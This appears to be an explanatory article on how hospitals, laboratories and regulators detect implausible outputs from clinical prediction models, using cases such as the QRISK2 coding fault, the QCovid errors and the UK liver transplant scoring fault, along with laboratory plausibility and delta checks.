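# How hospitals and regulators detect implausible outputs from deployed clinical prediction models

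## What clinical prediction models do and what makes an output implausible

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into a risk, a score or an expected outcome. These models range from regression equations that a doctor could work through with a calculator to machine-learning models with thousands of inputs. QRISK2, a calculator used in British general practice, estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Other models estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, or how long a patient would live after a liver transplant. Doctors act on the output, for instance by prescribing statins or choosing a larger operation.

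An estimated 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict the health risks of inpatients, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the supplier of their electronic health record, the system in which staff enter and read the details of a patient's care.

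Clinical prediction models occasionally produce implausible outputs, meaning outputs that conflict with domain logic. Domain logic is what must or should hold according to medical knowledge, such as physical limits and the direction in which a disease changes risk. For example, a UK score for allocating donor livers predicted that cancer lengthened survival. Most implausible outputs originate somewhere between the collection of a patient's data and the display of the prediction.

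### From the record to the alert

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and arrives at an emergency department at two in the afternoon with a cough and some confusion. She may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. If she does, early antibiotics and fluids would improve her chances. Her hospital runs a model much like version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2022. Organisations representing 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

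A nurse types in Ruth's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and the laboratory's system sends her blood results. The record stores each item with a local code, a value, a unit and a time.

The model cannot use these entries as they stand. Someone must link each item on its fixed list of inputs (66 for Epic's model) to the right place in this hospital's record, a step called mapping, and decide how to handle blank entries. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a version of Epic's model that was mapped to local equivalents, retrained on about 250,000 local patient encounters, and set to read blanks for oxygen delivery as room air. That default is correct for Ruth, who is breathing without help, but it would hide a sign of serious illness in a patient whose oxygen mask nobody charted.

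Epic's model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the patient by a few cut-offs and adds to or subtracts from a running total, which is converted to a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. At 2:15 Ruth's score is 9, based on her vital signs alone. At 3:00, with the blood results in, it is 41. A higher score indicates only that the danger is greater, so 41 does not mean a 41% risk of sepsis.

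The hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four US health systems. Ruth's score of 41 is above all of these thresholds, so her doctor gets an alert and either orders cultures and antibiotics or dismisses it. Other hospitals handle this last step differently. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch, described in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, updates hourly and displays patients on a web page.

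Mapping deserves the most suspicion because a wrong link seldom stops the software. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 research paper on predicting deaths in intensive care, describes two laboratory variables linked to the wrong identifiers and a mismatch in how the software filled in missing values. These faults changed the results without raising an error.

Live data also differ from the tidier research data that developers use to build models. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes an infection model that a University of Michigan team ran on a live feed for a year, then used to rescore the same patients from the research database. Of 8,070 inputs, 6,178 differed at least once. Most of the differences had little effect, but in 46 hospital stays the two risk scores differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 41 of those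 the live feed had failed on many days. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford team mapped its inputs carefully and still saw shifts once the model went live. Partway through, an update to the record system changed the names of medications, but the model's performance held up.

### Four kinds of implausible output

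Some values are impossible. In February 2021 a Liverpool journalist, Liam Thorp, was offered a Covid vaccine early because his doctor's surgery had recorded his height as 6.2 centimetres instead of six foot two. That gave him a body mass index (BMI) of 28,000, as HuffPost UK reported in *People Are Being Offered Jabs*. That BMI was used in a simple priority rule, not a prediction model, but a model could receive the same error and its output might hide it. A decision tree that splits patients at a BMI of 40 treats 28,000 the same as 41, so its score looks normal.

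A score can also contradict the patient's record. That same month, the National Health Service (NHS) in England used a model called QCovid to find people at high risk from Covid, who were told to stay at home and given priority for vaccination. They included healthy young women who had once had diabetes during pregnancy (gestational diabetes), which usually clears up after the birth. NHS Digital, which ran the system, acknowledged that the model may have counted some of these women as having diabetes (*NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield*, Digital Health, 2021).

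Missing data caused a related problem that is harder to see. According to Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, the software assigned a BMI of 31, which is in the obese range, to anyone without a recorded weight. About 430,000 patients had at least one such default. A slim person could get an absurd score, and checking the record would not reveal the error because it contained no weight.

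Other faults become visible only when one fact about a patient is changed. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a 2015 study of patients admitted to hospital with pneumonia, in which a model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Adding asthma to a patient's data made the predicted risk fall when it should have risen. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, but this was because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. The prediction would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care.

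Finally, a pattern of outputs across patients can be implausible because no change on the ward explains it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for reading mammograms. After a software update to the X-ray equipment subtly altered the images, the share of women whom the system would recall for more tests tripled, although neither the women nor the AI had changed. By contrast, when sepsis alerts surged at US hospitals in 2020, the pandemic was an obvious explanation. Any one of the extra mammogram recalls would have looked unremarkable. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that faults of this kind show up only in a stream of results.

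### Implausible is not the same as inaccurate

Judging a prediction model's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, usually for many patients. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis and she develops it, that alone does not make the prediction wrong, because about one in five patients given that risk should develop sepsis if the model is accurate. A doctor can use medical knowledge to judge immediately whether a prediction is plausible, without knowing the outcome.

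A clinical prediction model can give plausible but wrong scores for years. In 2016 TPP, whose SystmOne software many British family doctors use, found that its version of QRISK2 had been giving incorrect results because some diagnostic codes were missing and others were wrongly translated between two coding systems. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that the errors could date back to 2009. Most were small. If a man's true risk is 9% and the screen shows 11%, his doctor can't tell from the score alone that it is wrong. Low scores can be just as misleading. In Tuttle and colleagues' data from three Boston-area hospitals, 38% of sepsis cases never reached the alert threshold in the eight hours before onset.

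Surprising scores can be right. Wong and colleagues found that when the Epic model correctly predicted sepsis, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that clinicians suspected it. The alert may well have looked odd to staff during those hours. But Tuttle and colleagues counted about six false alerts for every true one, so a doctor who doubts a surprising alert will usually be right.

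The gestational diabetes episode shows that odd results can be a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of an error, and that it can be hard to tell at the time whether they are wrong. Pulse's *History of gestational diabetes prompting patients to shield under new algorithm* reports that when family doctors first queried the results, NHS Digital said the University of Oxford, which developed QCovid, had confirmed them as correct because these women do have a raised risk of type 2 diabetes. Within days NHS Digital was reviewing the algorithm, though it maintained that the high-risk label was appropriate for many of the women.

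Every check a hospital can run has limits. A plausibility check can be run immediately, but it misses any error that stays within medically believable bounds. Tighter bounds cause it to reject surprising outputs that are correct, which are much of the reason for having a model. An accuracy check can find the believable errors, but only once outcomes are known, and by then doctors have acted on the scores.

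### Calibration, AUROC and drift

Two measures of accuracy recur in this field, and a model can do well on one while failing the other.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If the model still predicts 100 cases per 1,000 patients and 200 occur, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 2. Good calibration would give a ratio near 1.

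AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random one who does not. For example, a model might predict sepsis risks of 60% and 30% for two patients who develop sepsis, and 40%, 20% and 10% for three who do not. Pairing each septic patient with each non-septic patient makes six pairs. The model ranks five correctly and misorders only the pair with risks of 30% and 40%, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

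AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it does not reflect some gross errors. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk of cancer would then appear to be in almost no danger. Their example is a real model for ovarian tumours, tested on 894 women. Its AUROC was a very good 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

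Drift is a change in the data, or in the relationship between the data and outcomes, after a model is deployed. Suppose a model is deployed on a ward where the average patient is 55 and 5 in 100 develop sepsis. If the average age rises to 68, the inputs have drifted. If the sepsis rate doubles to 10 in 100, the outcome has drifted. The relationship between them drifts if a new definition of sepsis lowers the number of patients counted as septic from 30 to 20 in every 100 with the same test results. Rotalinti and colleagues call these covariate, target and concept drift, respectively. Drift can worsen calibration without changing AUROC. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years in which the ranking of patients stayed stable while the predicted risks diverged from the actual ones.

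### Who could notice a fault

Ruth's doctor is with her and has information the model lacks, for instance that her pulse was high because she had just hurried in from the car park. Kim and colleagues examined large disagreements between their model and the doctors, and traced some of them to outside records and free-text notes that the model could not use. But a clinician deals with one patient at a time and generally cannot tell which values the software used to calculate the score.

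The hospital's data team can look at those values and at all patients' scores together. If it checks them, it is best placed to spot a renamed medication or a tripled alert rate (the share of scored patients for whom the model triggers a warning). In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated or monitored their models after putting them into use, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*.

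Vendors know how their models work internally and can compare hospitals. Epic, for example, recommended leaving out first-hour scores for patients without a blood count because its own validation studies had found those scores highly variable. A vendor may know much less about how local data are mapped to the model's inputs. The QRISK2 fault arose when TPP fitted a calculator supplied by another company, ClinRisk, to a different set of codes.

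A regulator has little information about any single patient, but it can connect complaints from many places and contact the supplier. The QRISK2 errors affected roughly 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices and were too few and too small for most practices to notice. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2016) investigated, and the calculator remained switched off until the supplier, TPP, had fixed it.

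Feng and colleagues argue that monitoring a model requires clinicians, administrators, IT staff, statisticians, developers and regulators to work together. They do not list patients, who were among the first to flag both Covid errors. Thorp rang his surgery to ask why he qualified for a vaccine, and women with no obvious risk factors rang theirs to ask why they had to stay at home. They could ask because they had received a text or a letter. Patients do not see a score that appears only on staff screens, like Ruth's, so they cannot query it.

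## Rules that check a patient's data and score

Ruth never sees her score, so she can't question it, but her hospital's software can check the score and the data behind it before her doctor acts on it. The software uses plausibility rules, which are written conditions that a patient's data or score must meet before staff see or use the score. For example, a rule can require an adult's weight to be between 30 and 300 kg. When a value breaks a rule, the software can block the score, substitute another value or flag the value for a person to review.

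*Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors* describes a framework, published by Kahn and colleagues in 2016, that sorts checks on health records into three categories. Conformance means that a value has the expected format, such as digits in a zip code field. Completeness means that the value is present. Plausibility means that the value could be true, given the patient's other data or the order of events. For example, *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* notes that a patient's date of birth must precede the date of treatment. Because these checks don't require knowing the true value, software can run them in seconds, but a wrong value can pass them all.

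### Checking one weight

Suppose Ruth weighs 150 lb (68 kg), and a nurse types 150 into a field that stores kilograms. Any model that uses weight will then calculate her result as if she weighed 150 kg.

Type and unit checks run first because the later checks do arithmetic. They reject letters in a number field, or a temperature in Fahrenheit where the model expects Celsius. Ruth's weight passes because 150 is a number and the record labels it as kilograms. If the scale had sent its reading directly to the record, labeled "lb", software could have converted it.

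A range check compares a value with fixed limits. The limits for adult weight have to admit the heaviest real patients, so 150 kg passes. Range checks work better when the limits depend on age. Jukaku and Lamba (2025), in *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care*, describe the case of Alexander Reid, whose English medical record gave him a height of 145 cm and a weight of 145 kg when he was 11. A few adults reach the resulting BMI of 69, but it should have raised questions about a child. Nobody corrected the error for 17 years. In 2021 it put him on the list of vulnerable patients, so he had his first AstraZeneca Covid vaccine earlier than his age allowed. Otherwise he would probably have become eligible after April 2021, when official advisers recommended against that vaccine for healthy people under 30. He died at 28 of a rare clotting reaction after the second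 dose. The official report on preventing similar deaths called for record systems that flag grossly abnormal values when staff enter them.

Consistency checks compare fields with each other. Ruth is 165 cm tall and her true BMI is 25, but entering her weight as 150 kg gives a BMI of 55. A BMI of 55 is extreme but possible, so a rule loose enough for real patients would accept it. In Reid's record, a consistency rule could have flagged that the height and weight were the same number.

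Comparing the weight with Ruth's previous one finally catches the error. Her record from last month lists 68 kg, so 150 kg would be an increase of (150 − 68) / 68, or 121%. The new value is also 2.2 times the old one, and there are 2.2 pounds in a kilogram, so the software could suggest that someone entered her weight in pounds.

Laboratories call this comparison a delta check. It needs an earlier value, which a new patient lacks, and that value must be correct. If the hospital had accepted 150 kg and weighed Ruth correctly the next day, the check would have flagged the correct weight as a 55% fall.

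Missing-data rules determine what happens when a field is blank. The software can refuse to calculate a score, fill in a value, or calculate the score and tell the doctor what was missing. Filling in a value is convenient, but the other rules may then miss the problem, because developers choose defaults that are within range. For example, the QCovid software gave people with no recorded weight a BMI of 31, which would pass any sensible range check. Missing data also doesn't always appear as a blank field. Records seldom contain an entry for "does not have diabetes", so software generally treats a missing diagnosis as the absence of the disease.

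### How laboratories release and hold results

Clinical laboratories apply rules like these to test results every day, a practice called autoverification. Software releases a result to the doctor without human review if it passes every rule, and otherwise holds it for a specialist. Laboratories have published how often the rules hold a result and how many errors they find.

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a system at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. Some of its rules check for problems with the analyser or the sample, such as a failed quality-control run or a clot. Others check the result itself, which must lie within the range the analyser can measure and within limits that the laboratory usually set by widening the normal range by the allowable measurement error. The result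 must not be a critical value, meaning one that needs urgent medical attention, and it must fit the patient's other results and the previous result for the same test. The system applies all the rules at once, holds any result that breaks one, and sends it to the specialist with a note of the rule it broke.

The consistency rules express known relations between results as arithmetic. Direct bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, so it cannot exceed the total. Potassium above 7 mmol/L together with calcium below 8 mg/dL suggests contamination with EDTA, a tube additive that can contain potassium and binds calcium. Such rules can find errors that range checks miss. According to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, a drug that interferes with a test or a fault in drawing up the sample can upset the relations between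 results without making any result extreme.

For the delta check, the laboratory calculates how far a result could move by chance. Two things vary: the analyser's measurements (CV_A) and the patient's own level from day to day (CV_W), both expressed as percentages. The limit is called the reference change value:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary. The 1.96 sets the limit so that a change due to chance alone exceeds it about one time in 20. If the analyser varies by 1.5% and the patient by 5%, the limit is about 14.5%. A rise in potassium from 4.0 to 4.5 mmol/L (12.5%) would pass, but a rise to 4.7 (17.5%) would not. The Turkish laboratory's actual limits were 14.4% for potassium and 95.1% for C-reactive protein, which rises steeply during infections. The laboratory ran the check only on patients with a result from the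 past 90 days.

The system released 71% of results without review, but only 21% of tubes, because a tube usually yields several results and a person has to step in if even one is held. The release rate ranged from 97.7% for LDL cholesterol to 23.5% for pro-BNP, a blood marker of heart failure. Emergency results came out a median of 6 minutes sooner than before, and routine ones 12 minutes sooner. Other laboratories report similar release rates, with 79% of samples in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* and 75% of specimens in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*.

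Missed errors are much harder to count than releases because staff have little reason to recheck a released result. During the thyroid laboratory's trial phase, two senior technologists reviewed 151 released results and found no errors. This is only moderately reassuring, because zero errors in 151 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, about 860 of the 43,224 specimens released in the first three months of full use would have had a wrong result.

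Another approach is to check which known errors the rules flag. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, tested limits on 43 erroneous reports at a Barcelona hospital. In 31 of them, fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample, and in the other 12 the sample had the wrong patient's label. They set the limits so that the most extreme 10% of ordinary changes would fall outside. The best single test, potassium, flagged 27 of the 42 reports that included it. Creatinine was better at finding mislabelled samples, flagging 10 of the 12. Glucose flagged only 3 of those but did well on contamination. The combined limits caught all 43 errors.

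That 100% overstates how well the method works, because all 43 errors came from a register of mistakes that the laboratory's staff had already spotted. Combining limits also increases false alarms. If five tests each independently flag 10% of ordinary changes, together they flag 41% of ordinary reports.

In routine use, most flags are false alarms. Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, followed 4,505 testing episodes flagged by delta checks at 49 laboratories. Staff found a testing problem, such as interference, contamination or clotting, in about 5% of them. Many of the other changes were real, caused by the patient's illness, treatment or a blood transfusion. Only 12 episodes involved a mislabelled sample, although catching these is one of the main reasons for delta checks. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube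 Errors* puts the rate of samples containing the wrong patient's blood at roughly 1 in 1,000, which is probably an underestimate, and describes existing defences, including delta checks, as limited.

The Barcelona and American figures are compatible because a check can flag nearly every known error and still be wrong 95% of the time it goes off, if errors are rare enough. A hospital that puts delta checks on a model's inputs can expect many false alarms for the same reason.

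### Bounds, withheld scores and refusals

Rules on the score run after the model has calculated it. The simplest set hard bounds, such as rejecting a probability above 100% or a negative survival time. Bounds catch gross software faults, for instance when two programs each multiply a risk of 0.2 by 100 to convert it to a percentage, and the result is 2,000. The software should withhold such a score rather than trim it to 100, because clinicians could mistake a score of 100 for a real emergency.

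A delta check is less useful on the score than on the inputs. Ruth's sepsis score rose from 9 to 41 in 45 minutes because her blood results had arrived. A limit on sudden changes in the score would have held back the alert when she needed it.

A hospital can also withhold a score when important inputs are missing. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, has 22 inputs, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces. Twelve are required, including blood pressure, temperature, white cell count and creatinine. If any of the twelve is missing, the screen shows the score as pending and lists the tests that staff still need to order or wait for. If any is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". For the other ten inputs, the software estimates missing values from the values it has, and the results screen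 lists the inputs that were unavailable. This is better than filling in a default value without telling the doctor, who can now see that the score is partly based on estimates.

The ten optional inputs include lactate, a blood test that doctors rely on heavily in suspected sepsis, so the choice of which inputs are compulsory is partly practical. An input can also be present but old. In the summary's sample screen, the sodium result is nearly eight hours older than the temperature.

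Withholding a score has a drawback in an emergency. Ruth's hospital had a score for her at 2:15 from her vital signs alone, while the ImmunoScore would not have produced one until her blood results came back. But a score of 9 that is about to become 41 may be worse than no score if it leads a doctor to relax. Epic's advice to leave out first-hour scores for patients without a blood count amounts to a withholding rule.

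Out-of-distribution detection means recognising patients unlike those in the training data, so that the model does not score them. Guan and colleagues class such patients as a cause of "hard failure", in which one strange input produces a confident but wrong prediction, unlike the slow decline caused by drift. The simplest method is a written rule that excludes certain patients. QRISK2, for example, is not meant for people over 85 or those who already have cardiovascular disease, whom doctors should treat as high-risk without calculating a score.

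Software can also measure how unusual a patient is. One standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how inputs move together. For two inputs, let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which the patient differs from the training average, and let r be the correlation between the inputs. The squared distance is

d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

If the upper and lower blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8, a patient two standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (d²) of 4.4. A patient two above on the upper reading and two below on the lower has a d² of 40. Separate range checks would treat the two patients alike. If the hospital excluded the most unusual 1% of patients, the cut-off would be about 9.2 (assuming bell-shaped data), so the first patient would be scored and the second would not.

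A rule may refuse to score a patient whose blood pressure readings are correct. A leaking aortic valve, for example, raises systolic pressure and lowers diastolic pressure. Refusal may still be right, because the model's training data included few such patients, but it leaves an ill patient without a score. The best way to detect them in practice is also unclear. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, which describes the agency's research programme, presents out-of-distribution detection as still a research project.

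### The QRISK2 fault in SystmOne

None of these rules stopped the errors in TPP's version of QRISK2, which lasted for up to seven years.

British family doctors could type a patient's details into the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne or let SystmOne fill them in from the record. Only scores that used data straight from the record were wrong, including those in searches for high-risk patients, according to Geddes in *In full*, a June 2016 letter from NHS England to practices. TPP, which makes SystmOne, had mistranslated codes from Read 2, which QRISK2 used to recognise diseases, into CTV3, which SystmOne used. Other codes were missing before the tool was added to SystmOne, TPP told Digital Health.

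Rheumatoid arthritis, for instance, raises a patient's QRISK2 score. If the translation missed a surgery's code for it, the calculator would calculate the score as if the patient did not have the disease, and the result would be too low. A code wrongly matched to a disease would make the score too high.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), but neither that document nor the regulator's notice explains how. Someone may have suspected a problem earlier, because GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. On 29 April practices learned the size of the problem and received a list of patients that went back only to October 2015. The calculator stayed on until May, when the MHRA directed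 TPP to disable it in the same week that Pulse made the fault public. The MHRA also planned to investigate whether the tool should have stayed active for so long.

The MHRA called the overall risk to patients low in its notice, which it updated on 9 June after TPP had fixed the problem. TPP said 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected.

Most of the errors were small, so the patients at risk of harm were those near the treatment thresholds. National guidance recommended statins for people with a ten-year risk above 20% until 2014, and above 10% after that. In 2012, a woman with a true risk of 21% and a displayed risk of 18% could have missed out on a statin. Others may have taken one unnecessarily, and the GP Grant Ingrams told Pulse that both kinds of error could cause harm.

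Recalculating the scores did not always show whether a patient should be on a statin. Some patients taking one had an original score above 10% and a new score below it. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without it. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to stay on the statin or try a period without it. TPP paid for a programme, running until October 2017, in which practices could claim £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed. For 270,000 patients, this would come to about £1.8 million.

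A consistency rule that compared diagnoses with prescriptions might have caught some cases of the mapping fault, such as a patient who took insulin but was entered in the calculator as not having diabetes. Range checks and score bounds would have missed the fault because the patients' data and scores were believable. A missing-data rule would have failed because a lost diagnosis looks the same as good health. A delta check on the score would have helped little because the same mapping would have distorted the score each year.

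The most promising checks would have tested the mapping. TPP could have listed every code that SystmOne users enter for each disease in the calculator and looked for codes without a match. Or it could have scored the same test patients twice, once from the record and once by typing in their details. Manual entry gave correct scores, so the two results would have differed for an affected patient. Either test would have taken far less work than reviewing a quarter of a million patients.

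Ardens, which makes templates for GP record systems, cited the 2016 incident when it decided not to build a calculator for QRISK3, the successor model, inside those systems. It instead directs doctors to the QRISK3 website, where they enter the risk factors by hand, and warns them that they may make mistakes. Jukaku and Lamba cite a study of staff who copied test results by hand, in which 3.7% of entries were wrong and 0.5% were potentially dangerous. But a mapping error recurs in every practice that uses the software, while a typing error affects one patient at a time and a doctor has some chance of noticing it.

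### What the FDA requires

To sell some types of medical device in the United States, manufacturers must meet "special controls" that the FDA sets for that type. Some of these controls deal directly with input quality.

The FDA classifies software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure as an adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator. The classification has applied since March 2018, but FDA (2022) added its special controls to the federal code later. The code's online edition, eCFR, still listed the category in July 2026. The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *21 CFR § 870.2210*, requires the manufacturer to describe how it controls the quality of sensor data and limits the effect of user errors and component failures on accuracy. Clinical data must show that the output is consistent across the range of data quality likely in hospitals, and the label must warn of sensor problems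 that could affect the measurements.

The controls for sepsis software go further on missing and altered inputs. FDA (2024) set them when it authorised the ImmunoScore, and they apply to later products of the same type. The order lists poor input data, missing inputs and unsupported hardware as risks to health because they could delay treatment or make it ineffective. The manufacturer must test what happens when inputs are missing, whether the output is reproducible when inputs change slightly, and the permitted range of each input. It must also show that any risk score is monotonic, meaning that a higher score consistently indicates a higher risk.

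Neither regulation specifies a range limit or a delta check, or requires the software to withhold a score. The manufacturer chooses the safeguards and presents the evidence to the FDA before sale. This is reasonable because the right limits differ between a pressure sensor and a blood test. But a product can pass all these tests and still receive the wrong data once a hospital connects it to its record system, as happened with QRISK2. The sepsis order's requirement that manufacturers monitor performance after sale is more relevant to such faults.

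### The cost of false holds

Holding a correct result takes up staff time, and if it happens often, staff stop investigating alerts. In Schifman and colleagues' study, the median laboratory had only three delta-check alerts per 1,000 tests, yet staff in a tenth of the laboratories left almost 80% or more of their alerts uninvestigated, according to Ford (2015), who interviewed two of the researchers. When staff did investigate, they checked the current sample 36 times more often than the previous one, although nearly a quarter of the problems were in the previous sample.

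This problem could be worse for prediction models because they use so many inputs. Epic's sepsis model has 66. If each input had a rule that wrongly held 1% of correct values, and these mistakes were independent, the rules together would hold 48% of scores (1 − 0.99⁶⁶). In practice the mistakes would overlap and the share would be lower, but a hospital still cannot put a strict rule on every input. It makes more sense to reserve strict rules for inputs that can change the score a lot. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* similarly advise laboratories against using a delta check for every test.

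Machine learning may reduce the number of false holds. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* cites a system for biochemistry tests that released 89.6% of results with very few missed errors. But a learned check is harder to inspect than a written rule and may need its own monitoring.

False holds are also most common among the sickest patients, whose values are the most extreme and change the fastest, and so break the most rules. Laboratories send critical values to a specialist, who checks them and contacts the doctor immediately, so a hold can speed up care. But a hospital that suppresses a sepsis score overnight may have nobody assigned to review it, which leaves the patient without a score.

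For many inputs, it is safer to display the score with a warning about the suspicious value than to hide the score. For example, a doctor can see at a glance whether a patient weighs 68 kg or 150 kg.

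## Tests of whether predictions move in the medically right direction

A directional test changes one fact about a patient and checks that the prediction moves in the medically expected direction. It can catch faults that plausibility rules miss, because those rules look at one patient's data and one score at a time. They could not have stopped the fault in the UK's scheme for allocating donor livers, where the patients' data were correct and their scores were within range. That fault shows up only if someone adds liver cancer to the record of a patient without cancer and sees the predicted survival go up.

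### How the Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, launched the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Under the scheme, most livers from donors who die of a brain injury go to a named patient anywhere in the country.

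The charity British Liver Trust describes three goals that such a scheme could have. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest with the new liver, and ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most life from it. The UK chose benefit, and measures it with the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS):

TBS = M2 − M1

A patient's score is M2, their expected survival with this particular liver, minus M1, their expected survival on the waiting list. Both count only the next five years, or 1,826 days. A patient who is expected to live 1,600 of those days with the liver and 600 without it scores 1,000. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the surgeons decline it, the liver passes to the next patient. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural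 Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

M1 is a Cox regression, a standard model for survival times. It starts from a baseline, which is the survival curve of a reference patient, and multiplies that patient's hazard (the risk of dying at any given moment) by a factor for each way in which another patient differs. If S₀ is the reference patient's chance of surviving a given period and m is the product of the other patient's multipliers, that patient's chance is

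S = S₀^m

The developers fitted M1 and M2 separately for patients with and without cancer, so the score uses four models. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes a waiting-list model for cancer patients with inputs that do not apply to other patients, such as the size and number of tumours. That model was also based on far fewer patients, 660 compared with 3,859 for the waiting-list model for patients without cancer.

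### Why adding cancer raised predicted survival

In March 2023, *The Lancet* published *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter by Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two colleagues. It showed that M1 predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant reduces the estimated benefit of having one, so having cancer lowered the patient's place on the list.

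An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference patient's one-year survival is 0.80 in the model for patients without cancer and 0.90 in the model for patients with it. A woman on the list has poor blood results that double her hazard in both models. Without cancer, her predicted one-year survival is 0.80² = 0.64. With cancer, the software switches to the other model and predicts 0.90² = 0.81. Having a tumour therefore lowers her predicted risk of dying from 36% to 19%. If her one-year survival with a transplant is 0.85 either way, the predicted benefit of a transplant drops from 21 percentage points to 4.

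Reading the coefficients would not reveal this fault. If a single model included cancer as an input, cancer would have its own multiplier, and a value below 1 would look wrong to any liver doctor. Neither model has such a multiplier, because one covers only patients with cancer and the other only patients without it. The existing multipliers can all look sensible. For example, a larger tumour can raise the hazard within the cancer model, as it should. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suggest that this is why the fault went unnoticed for so long, even though regression is usually considered easy to interpret.

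Comparing the two baselines doesn't settle the question either, because the reference patients differ. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the results paper that accompanies the methods, describes the patient without cancer as a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and a bilirubin of 62, and the patient with cancer as a 57-year-old man with a single 2.6 cm tumour and a bilirubin of 22. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, so the man with cancer has the healthier liver and may well live longer.

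This also means that the same patient will generally have different multipliers in the two models. In the example, the tumour lowers the woman's predicted survival only if her multiplier in the cancer model is above about 4.2. To check this, someone has to calculate both predictions for her.

### How the fault came to light

A committee of liver specialists, which had monitored the scheme since its launch, reviewed the number of offers and raised concerns that few named offers were going to certain groups, such as patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees the scheme's rules, agreed to set up a working unit to examine an update of the estimates.

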